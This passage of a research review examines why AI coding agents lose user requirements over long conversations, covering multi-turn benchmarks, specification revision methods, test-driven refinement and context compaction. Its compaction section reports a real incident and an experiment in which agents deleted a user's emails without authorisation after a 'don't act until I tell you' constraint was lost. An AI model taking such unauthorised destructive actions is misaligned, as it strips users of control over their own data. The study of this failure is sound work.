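A scaffold can remind the model of the requirements without training. Going by the scores in the table, SNOWBALL recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o, while RECAP recovered 44% and 52%, respectively. Warning the model that the user may reveal the task gradually raised scores by only about 1%.

Laban and Hayashi call RECAP unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. That objection is weaker in a specification loop, where the user's approval marks when to repeat all the requirements.

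A reminder in the same conversation still works less well than a fresh start. The last message in RECAP contains the same list of requirements as the only message in CONCAT, yet GPT-4o-mini scored about 18 points lower in RECAP and GPT-4o about 14 points lower. The main difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. In RECAP, the model was also told that those answers were wrong, but this wasn't enough to make it disregard them. Laban and Hayashi advise users who get stuck to have the model consolidate everything they have said, then take the result to a new conversation.

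### Newer models and coding agents

All the models in the original experiment are now old. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated it in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new figure as a comparison with CONCAT, and on that baseline the original loss would have been about 36%.

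Other tests of recent models give mixed results. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2's Python score fell from 83.2 to 39.4 when the instruction came in pieces, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's fell only from 98.3 to 78.4. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested systems that look up documents before answering, reports that at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

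None of these models could run its code and read the errors, as a coding agent can. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats the 39% as evidence that models commit too early, not as an estimate of how much coding agents lose. The best test on current agents, *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite effect. It tested 12 models on 61 tasks in existing software projects, with Claude Code as the scaffold for every model.

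| How the user gives the requirements | Tasks completed, average of 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start, in one coding session | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with up to two reports of failures per stage | 64.1% | 72.1% |

All 12 models completed more tasks when the requirements came in stages. This doesn't show that late requirements are harmless, because the agents also got more sessions to work in. Before each new request, software checked the program and left anything that already worked out of the request, so the agent also learned what was still missing. The user only added requirements, whereas the office manager withdrew one when she replaced 90 days with 60.

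The agents had as much trouble recovering from errors as the chat models. When a stage failed its checks, agents given a failure report got everything working within two revisions only 15.4% of the time. Of the requirements that had already passed, 11.4% failed at a later check. The losses were larger in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), where six models lost previously correct behaviour on 40% to 73% of tasks over eight turns and rarely restored it.

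### Whether ambiguity explains the loss

Liu and colleagues reject the idea that models are simply unreliable in long conversations. They argue that the model misunderstands what the user wants. Users leave things out, and training rewards a model for giving a helpful answer straight away, so it fills the gaps with what a typical user would mean. If the user then adds a detail without objecting to the last answer, the model may take this as approval. In their notation, $C$ is the conversation so far, $I$ a possible intention and $R$ the response:

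$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

The first factor is how well the model carries out an intention it has understood, and the second is how likely it is to infer that intention from the conversation. Liu and colleagues claim that the second factor causes the loss, and that larger models or better training alone can't fix it, because the conversation lacks the necessary information.

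Researchers reran Laban and colleagues' experiment using only the four tasks with clear right and wrong answers. They also put the pieces of each instruction in a logical order because, they write, the original revealed them at random, though Laban and colleagues say their simulated user chose whichever piece fitted best. Splitting the instructions still lowered scores, with GPT-4o-mini's average falling from 86.9 to 53.6.

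The proposed remedy places a second model, the Mediator, between the user and the assistant. It reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which is all the assistant sees. The Mediator follows a short list of rules that another model derives from paired examples. Each pair matches a failed conversation, in which the request was split over several turns, with the complete instruction that succeeded. The Mediator raised GPT-4o-mini's average score to 73.9, and it raised GPT-5.2's by 24 points and DeepSeek's by 21. On GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary summary of the conversation reached only 54.7, and Mem0, a tool that stores and retrieves facts about the user, reached 56.5.

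The weak result for Mem0 suggests that forgetting isn't the main problem. The Mediator's success doesn't establish that ambiguity is the main problem either, because the Mediator both clarifies the request and keeps the assistant from seeing its own earlier answers, and either change could explain the gain. One of the Mediator's published example rules is to ignore the AI's responses. Listing the user's requirements, as CONCAT does, may work better still. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 with CONCAT in the original experiment, about ten points more than with the Mediator, even though its scores on complete instructions were almost identical in the two studies.

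In CONCAT, models get all the pieces of the task in a single message and usually solve it. The user has revealed the same pieces by the end of a split conversation, so the model is no longer missing information at that point. Although ambiguity can explain why the first answer is wrong, it can't easily explain why the model is still wrong after the user has revealed everything.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on the split maths problems. They kept the user's messages and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder. Accuracy partly recovered, although the user's messages were as ambiguous as before. In real chats, they found that GPT-5.2 wrongly carried over something from its earlier replies in about 14% of turns. In one example, a user asked for a different method of plotting data, and the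 model kept a setting that belonged to the old method.

The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 of the errors they retested disappeared. This result mainly rules out length as the cause. It is weaker evidence than it seems because a model can't carry over code from a reply that is no longer there.

Together, these experiments favour the original explanation, with ambiguity usually causing the first mistake. Liu and colleagues are right that the benchmark is weak in one respect, since its simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption. The office manager did object when the first draft deleted her files. But the low recovery rate that Feng and colleagues found suggests that explicit corrections often fail too.

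Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) propose another cause in *SeDT*, which is that the model has no indication of which earlier messages matter most. Their software scores each message for relevance to the final goal and labels it "confirmed" or "uncertain". This improved results for all three models they tested, but the labels can be misleading. In their worked example, a maths problem about dance students, the software labels both the question and a fact needed to answer it "uncertain". A constraint like "skip the legal folder" might also be labelled "uncertain", since it has little to do with the general aim of tidying files.

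### Training a model to keep a short memory

If a model's old answers get in the way, it could keep only brief notes on what the user has said. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to do this. At each turn the model receives the question $q$, its current notes $m_t$ and a new piece of information $s_t$, and it rewrites the notes in at most 256 tokens. After $K$ pieces, it answers from the question and the notes alone:

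$$m_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, m_t, s_t), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, m_{K+1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, and the symbol $\sim$ means that it generates the text on the left from the inputs on the right.

In training, the model works through each problem four times, and software checks only the final answers. The training signal for each attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the four. If one attempt is right and three are wrong, the right one gets $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ and the others get $-0.25$. Every rewrite of the notes within an attempt receives that attempt's signal, so the model gradually learns to write notes that lead to correct answers without being told what good notes look like.

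Luo and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on school maths problems split across several turns. With notes as its only memory, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 19.9% to 79.9%, and the larger one's from 37.0% to 87.7%. On harder problems it hadn't been trained on, the larger model improved from 26.0% to 63.8%. The models trained to take notes also beat versions trained with the whole history by 15 to 36 points, even when both could see the full history during the test. Learning to take notes apparently taught the models to combine scattered information as well as compress it.

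*Found in Conversation* (2026) describes another training method. It recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance, although the smallest model got worse at single-message tasks. These results are evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim that training can't close the gap.

A specification is a harder case than a maths problem. Luo and colleagues repeat the question at every turn, so the model knows from the start what it will have to answer, and no later fact cancels an earlier one. The model also answers only at the end, which may account for part of the benefit. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, the model learns to keep only what the check covers. If no test checked that the script left the legal folder alone, training would not reward the model for keeping that requirement in its notes.

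### Withholding code until the specification is settled

These findings support the basic design of a specification loop, though none of the experiments tested it directly. An agent that waits for approval and then writes code from one complete document is closer to CONCAT than to SHARDED, and it has no early program to patch.

An agent that waits to write code can still commit too early, because its first draft of the specification is itself an early answer. Each revision starts from text the agent wrote when it knew less. If an early draft had the script delete old files, a line about how long deleted files stay recoverable could remain after the user has ruled out deletion. The agent can reduce this risk by asking questions before it drafts and by leaving undecided points open.

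The gap between RECAP and CONCAT suggests that the agent should write the code in a new session, using the approved specification but not the conversation that produced it. But if the agent dropped a requirement during a revision, such as the legal exemption, the new session won't have it. The agent should therefore check the specification against the user's messages before discarding them. It may also need some of its own replies because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a message like "The second one is not working" can't be understood without the reply it refers to.

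Consolidating requirements can also hide uncertainty about them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a document that contains both settled requirements and unresolved questions, and warns against a rewrite that "silently turns ambiguity into authority". If the specification includes only one meaning of "show me the list first", the agent in the coding session can't tell from it that the user may have meant something else.

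Finally, an agent with a complete specification can still build the program in stages. The results from Feng and colleagues suggest that, on larger projects, an agent may do better if it builds and checks one part at a time. In their tests the user also revealed the requirements in stages, so it is not yet known whether staged building works as well when the agent has the whole specification from the start.

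## Revising the specification and deciding when it is finished

When a user corrects a draft specification, most of the document is usually fine, so the agent has to change the part she objected to without damaging the rest. It can rewrite the whole document, edit only the affected clauses, or leave the text alone and add a dated entry recording the correction. It also has to decide when to stop revising, which is harder when no user is there to make that decision.

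### Rewriting, editing and appending

Suppose the office manager's specification has four lines when she asks for 60 days instead of 90:

1. The script looks for files that nobody has touched for 90 days.
2. It moves them to an archive folder and never deletes anything.
3. It skips the legal folder.
4. It keeps a log of every file that passes the 90-day limit.

Each way of making the correction can go wrong.

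| Method | Specification afterwards | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite | "The script archives files untouched for 60 days, never deletes anything and logs each file over the limit." | The legal exemption is gone |
| Local edit | Line 1 now gives 60 days, and lines 2 to 4 are the same as before | Line 4 still gives 90 days |
| Dated entry | All four lines are the same as before, followed by "Round 4: use 60 days, not 90" | Lines 1 and 4 are out of date |

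In a full rewrite, the model generates every line again, including those unrelated to the correction. It may lose a rule while merging several to make the text read better. For a local edit, the model specifies only which lines to change, and ordinary software copies the others exactly, so the legal exemption is preserved. But the model has to find every line that the correction affects, and here it missed the log. Adding a dated entry can't damage the existing text, but anyone who reads the file later has to work out which lines still apply.

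Rewriting also gets riskier as the document grows. If each clause has a 98% chance of surviving a rewrite, a model that rewrites an entire 30-clause specification in each of 20 rounds will lose about 10 clauses on average. If it rewrites only one clause per round, it will lose at most 0.4 clauses on average. Both estimates assume that losses are independent and that nobody notices them.

### Context collapse

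A model can also lose almost all of a document in a single rewrite. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this "context collapse" in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They saw it happen to an agent that performs everyday tasks in apps such as email. The agent kept a document of advice for itself, and a model rewrote the whole document at every step. At step 60, the document was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no document.

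Their remedy, ACE, stores the advice as a list of short items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or done harm. One model call attempts a task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third writes only the new items. Ordinary software merges these into the list, so no model has to regenerate the old ones.

Zhang and colleagues also ran ACE without the itemised updates, and it completed 67.3% of one set of tasks, compared with 76.2% for the full method. The updates therefore account for about 70% of ACE's improvement over the agent with no advice. Small updates also cost less. On a test of labelling financial documents, ACE's model calls cost $2.90, compared with $17.70 for the older method, which rewrites the whole document.

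The collapse is a single observed case, and the document contained advice rather than a user's requirements. A specification could use the same itemised updates, but ACE's ways of keeping its list short could remove requirements the user still needs. ACE merges items with similar meanings and can prune items that seem to be of little use. It may treat "skip the legal folder" and "skip the payroll folder" as near-duplicates, although the user needs both. It could also prune a rule that matters once a year, because the rule would rarely count as helpful. The agent should remove a clause from a specification only when the user withdraws it.

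### How deployed tools record changes

GitHub's Spec Kit combines local edits with dated entries. According to GitHub, each phase produces a text file that feeds the next, starting with the specification, then a technical plan, then a task list. The "clarify" command looks for gaps in the specification and ranks them by their likely impact multiplied by how uncertain the answer is. It then asks the user one question at a time, with a recommended option or a suggested answer.

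According to the guide hosted by Mintlify, the command records each question and answer under a heading with the session's date. It also updates the relevant sections of the specification and saves the file immediately. If the office manager says the script should show her the list on every run, her answer appears in both the log and the main text. If a later revision drops the requirement from the text, the agent could still recover it from the log.

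The log covers only answers to the tool's questions, so a correction she volunteers, such as "skip the legal folder", would need a separate entry. It also doesn't distinguish a recommendation she accepted without much thought from a preference she stated herself.

Another command checks whether the specification, plan and tasks are consistent with each other and with the project's standing principles, according to Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit*. This would catch a plan that deletes files when the specification forbids it, but not a requirement that is missing from every document.

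Amazon's Kiro follows a similar sequence, taking the user through requirements, design and a task list before it generates any code, as Piskala describes. Tessl takes the spec-as-source approach and regenerates the code whenever the specification changes.

### Using tests to choose between revisions

A revision can make a specification worse, so an agent needs some way to compare versions. Tian (2026), in *WiseSpec*, judges each version by the code that an agent writes from it. Kuang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *REAgent*, a team that included Tian, describe an almost identical system in more detail. Both systems start from a request to change an existing program, usually a bug report, and work in a loop:

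1. The agent reads the request and the relevant code, then writes a specification under nine headings. These cover matters such as how to reproduce the problem, what should happen instead and which parts of the code to change.
2. It writes the code change, along with tests based on the same specification. REAgent writes ten test scripts, and the score is the share of them that the change passes.
3. If the change passes every test, the agent accepts it and stops. Otherwise, a model looks for three types of defect in the specification and writes advice on how to fix them.
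4. The agent revises the specification and repeats the test. It always continues from the version with the highest score so far, which Tian calls a greedy strategy. If a piece of advice didn't raise the score, the system records it as a counterexample so that the model tries something else next time.

REAgent allows four rounds by default and then uses the best version it has found.

The three types of defect are conflict, omission and ambiguity. The office manager's specification would have a conflict if it told the script to delete old files, since she asked for an archive. It would have an omission if it left out the legal folder, and an ambiguity if it said "show the list first".

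Tian compared WiseSpec with other coding agents on 100 tasks sampled from each of three standard tests. The table gives the share of tasks solved by WiseSpec and by Claude Code, the strongest of the other agents. The last row comes from a separate experiment with a newer model.

| Model | Test | Claude Code | WiseSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | SWE-bench Lite | 36% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | SWE-bench Verified | 46% | 51% |
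| DeepSeek-V3.2 | SWE-bench Pro | 24% | 35% |
| Qwen-Plus | SWE-bench Lite | 26% | 28% |
| Qwen-Plus | SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen-Plus | SWE-bench Pro | 20% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 53% | 56% |

WiseSpec's headline gain of 13 percentage points is an average over three competing agents, two of which are much weaker than the third, Claude Code. The average gain over Claude Code alone is about 5 points in the main experiment.

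Sorting defects into types probably doesn't account for most of the benefit. When Kuang and colleagues replaced that step in REAgent with ordinary feedback from failed tests, the share of tasks solved fell by only 2.3 points. It fell by 7.7 points when they had a model judge the specification directly instead of running tests, and by 9.5 points when they replaced the agent's exploration of the code with a keyword-based search.

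The tests were often wrong. Kuang and colleagues counted a test script as correct if it reproduced the original bug, passed once they applied the known fix, and didn't fail on behaviour that was supposed to stay the same. Even after four rounds, fewer than half of REAgent's scripts were correct on average, compared with 13% for plain test generation. A good specification can therefore get a low score, and the agent may then change it to satisfy a faulty test.

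A bad specification can also get a perfect score. REAgent bases its tests on the specification and updates them as the specification changes. If a revision dropped the office manager's legal exemption, the new tests might not check for it either. The script could then pass all ten tests while archiving her contracts, and the agent would stop without comparing the specification with her request.

Better specifications don't solve this problem, because agents struggle to write thorough tests even from detailed ones. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, gave agents specifications for 165 existing applications and asked for a full set of tests. They then ran the tests on copies of each application in which they had broken one requirement. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 55.5% of these faults and GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%, although about 95% of the tests were valid.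 A program that passes such tests may still violate many requirements.

### Tracing a failed test to its clause

A failed test is more useful if the agent knows which requirement it concerns. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, which is built around this idea. VeriSpecGen writes specifications in Lean, a language that lets a computer check preconditions and postconditions.

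VeriSpecGen first splits a description into atomic requirements, each of which covers one behaviour that a test can check. For a function that finds the most frequent element in a list, there are three:

- the list must not be empty
- the result must occur at least as often as any other element
- if several elements tie, a stated rule decides between them

For each requirement, a model writes examples that the specification should accept and others that it should reject. The software records which requirements each test covers. If $F(S)$ is the set of tests that specification $S$ fails, and $\pi(t)$ is the set of requirements linked to test $t$, the requirements to look at are

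$$R_{\text{fail}}(S) = \bigcup_{t \in F(S)} \pi(t)$$

In the example, the first draft accepts 2 as the answer for the list [1, 2]. Both numbers occur once, so the tie-breaking rule excludes 2. The software links the failed test to that rule and prompts the model to repair the corresponding clause while preserving what is already correct. It then runs all the tests again, including those for clauses that should not have changed. Once everything passes, a model writes harder tests designed to break the specification. VeriSpecGen stops when these tests find no errors or after 25 rounds.

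Ye and colleagues compared the full method with simpler versions on Verina, a benchmark with its own hidden tests. The table gives the share of specifications that were correct.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no revision | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| The model judges and revises its own draft | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Tests, but no atomic requirements or tracing | 73.8% | 20.9% |
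| Full method without the harder tests | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| Full method | 86.6% | 50.3% |

Revision without tracing helped the stronger model but made the weaker one worse, even with test results. A weaker model may fail to identify which clause caused a failure and so change correct ones. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of splitting the description from the effect of tracing, because the third version lacks both.

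The same approach could work for a specification in plain English. The office manager's agent could link "skip the legal folder" to a test that puts an old contract in that folder and checks that the script leaves it there. If a later revision dropped the exemption and the script archived the contract, the test would fail and point to the missing clause. This only works if the agent keeps the test when it revises the specification, rather than deriving new tests from each version.

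### Fourteen rounds of revision on a large program

Existing tests cannot show whether some changes work. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) reports one such change to a coding agent of 717,725 lines, which Abenhaïm had written and maintained alone. Closing the agent's panel used to stop any running request. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue in the background, so that a user who reopened the panel would find the output intact and still arriving. Many parts of the program relied on the panel staying open.

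An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a specification for changes to 110 files. Then, in separate sessions, it compared the specification with the program's source code, reported defects and rewrote the document. It made about 85 corrections in the first 13 cycles and expanded the scope to 160 files as it discovered more dependencies. It found no defects in the fourteenth cycle, so Abenhaïm froze the specification.

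The agent wrote the code and fixed the errors that stopped it from compiling or passing unit tests. It then compared the code with the frozen specification in 17 further cycles and made 116 corrections, for a total of 201 across both stages. He stopped after two cycles in a row with nothing to correct, and only then ran the program. It worked as specified on the first run, and he saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions. The whole process took three days and cost $2,430.

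One success shows that an agent can make a change this large without anyone reviewing the code, but not how often the method would succeed or whether the method was responsible. Abenhaïm didn't try the same task with fewer cycles or with no specification, and his company makes the agent. He acknowledges these limits and has published the session logs. The count of 201 is also partly an estimate, because he lost the records for five of the revision cycles and estimated five corrections for each.

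Corrections did not taper off gradually, as they should have if the agent had been working through a fixed stock of defects. The last five revision cycles made 11, 7, 9, 8 and 0 corrections, and the last five checks of the code made 4, 4, 10, 0 and 0. The agent may have introduced new defects as it fixed old ones, or it may have searched harder in some sessions than in others. The log of the final revision cycle is only two pages long, while the one before it is 25. The short log could reflect a thorough check that found nothing to correct, or a superficial one.

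The revision cycles compared the document with the existing code, which can't show what the user wants from a new feature. Abenhaïm skimmed the first version of the specification, which reached 55 pages by the time he froze it. After release, he changed his mind about one interface decision, which the audits could not have caught.

### When to stop

An agent that audits its own work can stop when it finds no new defects. How reliable this rule is depends on how thorough each pass is. If a pass has a probability $q$ of finding a given defect, $k$ independent passes will all miss it with probability $(1-q)^k$. With $q = 0.3$, two passes would both miss the defect 49% of the time. Passes by the same model are also likely to miss the same defects, in which case a second pass that finds nothing is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

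The evidence is better when the agent can check the specification against something it didn't write. Egashira and colleagues had a working program and a set of tests for every application in their benchmark. They had agents write new programs and tests from each draft specification, then determined whether the agent or the specification caused each failure. They kept revising until the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failures among the generated tests. A user with an idea for a new program has no existing program or tests to check the specification against.

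Another option is to stop when more rounds no longer improve the score. With DeepSeek-V3.2, REAgent solved 25.7% of tasks with one round, 34.7% with four and about 36% with ten, so most of the gain came within the first four rounds. But these figures come from the benchmark's hidden tests, whose results the agent can't see while it works. It sees only its score on its own tests, which can level off or reach 100% while the specification is still wrong.

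Of these rules, only user approval can settle whether the specification describes what the user wants. Spec Kit asks for approval at every phase, and GitHub tells users to look for omissions and edge cases before they move on. However, Agarwal and colleagues found that many users read only part of a specification, which weakens this rule.

Revising a specification without user feedback can make a misunderstanding harder to spot. Suppose a user says "show me the list first", meaning every time, but the agent takes it to mean just this once. The agent writes a specification, tests and a script based on that reading. Each round of revision makes the text clearer and removes any wording that hinted at what the user meant. All the tests pass and an audit finds no contradictions, because the specification, tests and script share the same mistake.

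WiseSpec and VeriSpecGen are both vulnerable to this problem because neither consults a user. Both go back to the original request, but that doesn't help if the request has two meanings. In the VeriSpecGen experiments, a program written by a model also supplied the tests' expected outputs. If that program broke ties the wrong way, the tests would push the specification towards the same mistake. Benchmarks tend to understate the danger because their tasks have a fixed correct answer and usually a fairly complete description.

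It therefore makes sense to run the automatic checks first and ask for approval afterwards. If the agent keeps revising after the user has approved a version, it will build from text she hasn't approved. She doesn't have to reread the whole document each time, because ordinary software can compare the new version with the last one she approved and list every clause the agent added, changed or removed. The agent can add any phrase of hers that it had to interpret, with the meaning it chose. For the office manager, that might be two lines: the legal exemption is gone, and the script will show the list only once.

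## What is lost when a long conversation is summarised

After many rounds of corrections, file reads and test runs, a conversation gets too long for the context window. Most scaffolds then use compaction, in which a model summarises the conversation and the agent continues from the summary. The full transcript usually stays on disk, but the model no longer receives it. If the office manager says "skip the legal folder" and compaction happens before the agent has updated the specification, the agent keeps that requirement only if the summary includes it.

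### How compaction works

In most coding agents, compaction has four steps:

1. The scaffold counts the tokens in the conversation, $\ell(H)$, and starts compaction when they reach a fixed share $\alpha$ of the window $L_{\max}$, that is, when $\ell(H) \ge \alpha L_{\max}$. According to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the share is usually 90% to 95%.
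2. It sends the conversation to a model, usually the one doing the task, with a prompt that asks for a summary.
3. It builds a new context from the agent's standing instructions, the summary and, in some agents, the latest messages word for word.
4. The agent carries on. When the context fills up again, the model summarises the old summary together with everything that has happened since.

Summarisation prompts differ in whether they mention the user's constraints. Anthropic's documented prompt covers anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The prompt in Pi, an open-source coding agent, has a separate heading for constraints and preferences.

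Summaries also stay short however long the conversation was. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model's summaries grew only from 672 to 857 tokens when the conversation grew from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The summary of the longer conversation therefore had to cover ten times as much material in about the same space, which left less room for each sentence the user wrote.

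An agent could avoid summarising earlier summaries by going back to the full transcript each time. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) argues that this costs too much. With Claude Fable 5, turning an 800,000-token history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. But most of that time goes on writing an unusually long summary. At the same rates, an 800-token summary would take about 12 seconds to write and cost four cents, plus $8 for reading the history. The agent would still have to pay to read the history for every new summary, and a long enough history would no longer fit in the context window.

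Real agents vary these steps. The table combines Rombaut's reading of open-source scaffolds with Tirmazi and colleagues' descriptions of Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

| Agent | What happens when the context fills up |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent | The scaffold keeps the first and the latest tool results and drops the others, without a summary |
| Codex | A model summarises the conversation, and the scaffold puts the session's initial context back in |
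| Claude Code | The scaffold first shortens large tool outputs, then has a model summarise if it still needs space |
| OpenCode | The scaffold replaces all but the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output with markers, then has a model summarise |
| Gemini CLI | A model writes a structured summary, then checks whether anything critical is missing |
| Cline | The model can ask for compaction itself, and the scaffold can also start it at a threshold |
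| OpenHands | A model summarises, but the scaffold keeps every original event so that the session can be replayed |

Removing old tool output first is sensible because the agent can often run the tool again. Gemini CLI's check is useful, but it relies on the model to recognise what is critical, and the model can also get this wrong when it writes the first summary. Codex warns users that several compactions in one thread can make the model less accurate.

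### Summarising before the next question is known

The model has to write the summary before it knows what the agent will need next. Tirmazi and colleagues build their theory on this point. Let $X$ be the history, $m$ a summary of at most $B$ bits, $q$ the next question and $\hat a$ the agent's answer:

$$m = \mathrm{Cond}(X), \qquad \hat a = \mathrm{Int}(m, q)$$

$\mathrm{Cond}$ is the call that writes the summary, and $\mathrm{Int}$ is the later call that reads it. The question $q$ appears only in the second equation, so the summary can't depend on it.

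Tirmazi and colleagues prove that compaction, the summarising of a long conversation, is equivalent to one-way communication, a well-studied problem in computer science. In that problem, Alice knows the history, Bob knows the question, and Alice can send Bob one message before he answers. The shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is as long as the shortest message that does so. Existing results about such messages therefore also apply to compaction.

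Some loss is unavoidable when a summary is too short to record everything the user said. Suppose a user has declared each of 20 folders either off limits or not. There are $2^{20}$ possible combinations but only $2^{19}$ different 19-bit summaries, so at least two combinations must share a summary. Those two differ on at least one folder. An agent working from the summary will make the same decision about that folder in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them.

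This limit rarely matters for a specification, because 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. A summary of several hundred tokens has room for "skip the legal folder". If that instruction is missing, the model dropped it when selecting what to keep. The theory explains why this selection is hard, but it doesn't predict how often the model gets it wrong.

Models can also preserve far less information than the available space allows. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the later questions would only be about whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors in the same space. Few conversations resemble such a list, but the model had the advantage of being told the type of question in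 advance.

### Emails deleted without permission

Wang and colleagues study the loss of side constraints, which are user instructions about how to do a task, such as "Don't send anything until I've seen the draft." Removing a side constraint does not change the task's goal. The constraint applies until the user changes or withdraws it, or its scope ends.

The first experiment is based on an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that her agent had started deleting her emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. In the experiment, a simulated user asks an agent to go through an inbox of 460 emails and suggest which to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent runs on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and its deletion tool has no approval step. Compaction happens at 100,000 tokens, before the agent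 has read the whole inbox. The user then sends a message such as "Keep going", which doesn't authorise any deletion.

No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. When the user repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the figure fell to 13 of 100.

The 100 sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases, so they are not fully independent. Five of the 20 summaries contained the constraint. Agents deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions that continued from those five (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%).

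The absence of deletions before compaction is an imperfect baseline, because no agent worked through the second half of the inbox with its full history, and some might have started deleting near the end anyway. It is better to compare the agents that had the constraint repeated with those that didn't, since both groups continued from the same summaries and mailboxes. This comparison suggests that losing the constraint caused more than half of the deletions, but also that some agents delete emails even when the constraint is repeated.

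### How often constraints survive

CONPACT, the larger test by Wang and colleagues, measures this loss. It uses 150 long histories, 50 each from ordinary chats, agents using tools and agents doing online research. The researchers wrote 15 side constraints, such as "don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and added them to each history one at a time, giving 750 cases in each setting. In the standard version, the constraint is in the user's first message and begins "For the rest of this session". After compaction, GPT-5.4 judges whether the summary still contains the constraint. Its verdicts matched a human's on all 50 examples checked.

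The table gives the share of constraints that survived. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini.

| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less informative words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
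| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average over the whole table is 17%, but that includes two methods that don't write summaries, one of which is bound to lose a constraint from the first message. The average for the model-written summaries alone is 23%. Neither average is a good guide to any particular agent, since the results range from 0% to 98%.

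The chat results probably overstate the loss. Wang and colleagues built each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations, so the constraint came from the first of many loosely related topics. A person summarising such a history might drop it too. This explanation doesn't apply to the research histories in the 100,000-token tests, where the user wrote only one message, which contained the constraint.

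Three things made constraints more likely to survive:

- Shorter histories helped. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens.
- So did a later position. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, 36% of constraints survived from the user's first message, 57% from the middle of the history and 80% from the last message.
- Emphasis helped a little. With Anthropic's prompt, the same model kept 9% of plainly worded constraints and 22% of those introduced with "This is an important constraint:". Adding "For the rest of this session" as well raised this only to 24%.

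Repeating a constraint also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions, which is far more than a user should have to type. Because of the effect of position, the oldest decisions in a specification loop are most at risk, and the user often considers these settled.

The constraints in these tests were artificial, so Wang and colleagues also collected 126 from real GitHub issues (requests to change a program) that coding agents had worked on. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them, but losing them mattered less than losing the artificial ones. In multiple-choice questions testing whether the model would follow a constraint, it chose the right answer at least 80% of the time after every method, even one that kept under 1% of the constraints. Many real constraints may just describe what a sensible programmer would do anyway.

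### Effective retention

A model may follow a constraint by luck or habit, so compliance after compaction overstates how much of the user's instruction has survived. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a measure called effective retention:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\bar c_{\text{comp}} - \bar c_{\text{full}}}{\bar c_{\text{ub}} - \bar c_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $\bar c_{\text{comp}}$ is the compliance rate after compaction, and $\bar c_{\text{full}}$ is the rate with a full history that never contained the constraint. The upper bound, $\bar c_{\text{ub}}$, is the rate when the constraint is added after the summary, just before the test question. A score of 1 means compaction did not reduce compliance, and 0 means compliance was the same as if the constraint had never been given.

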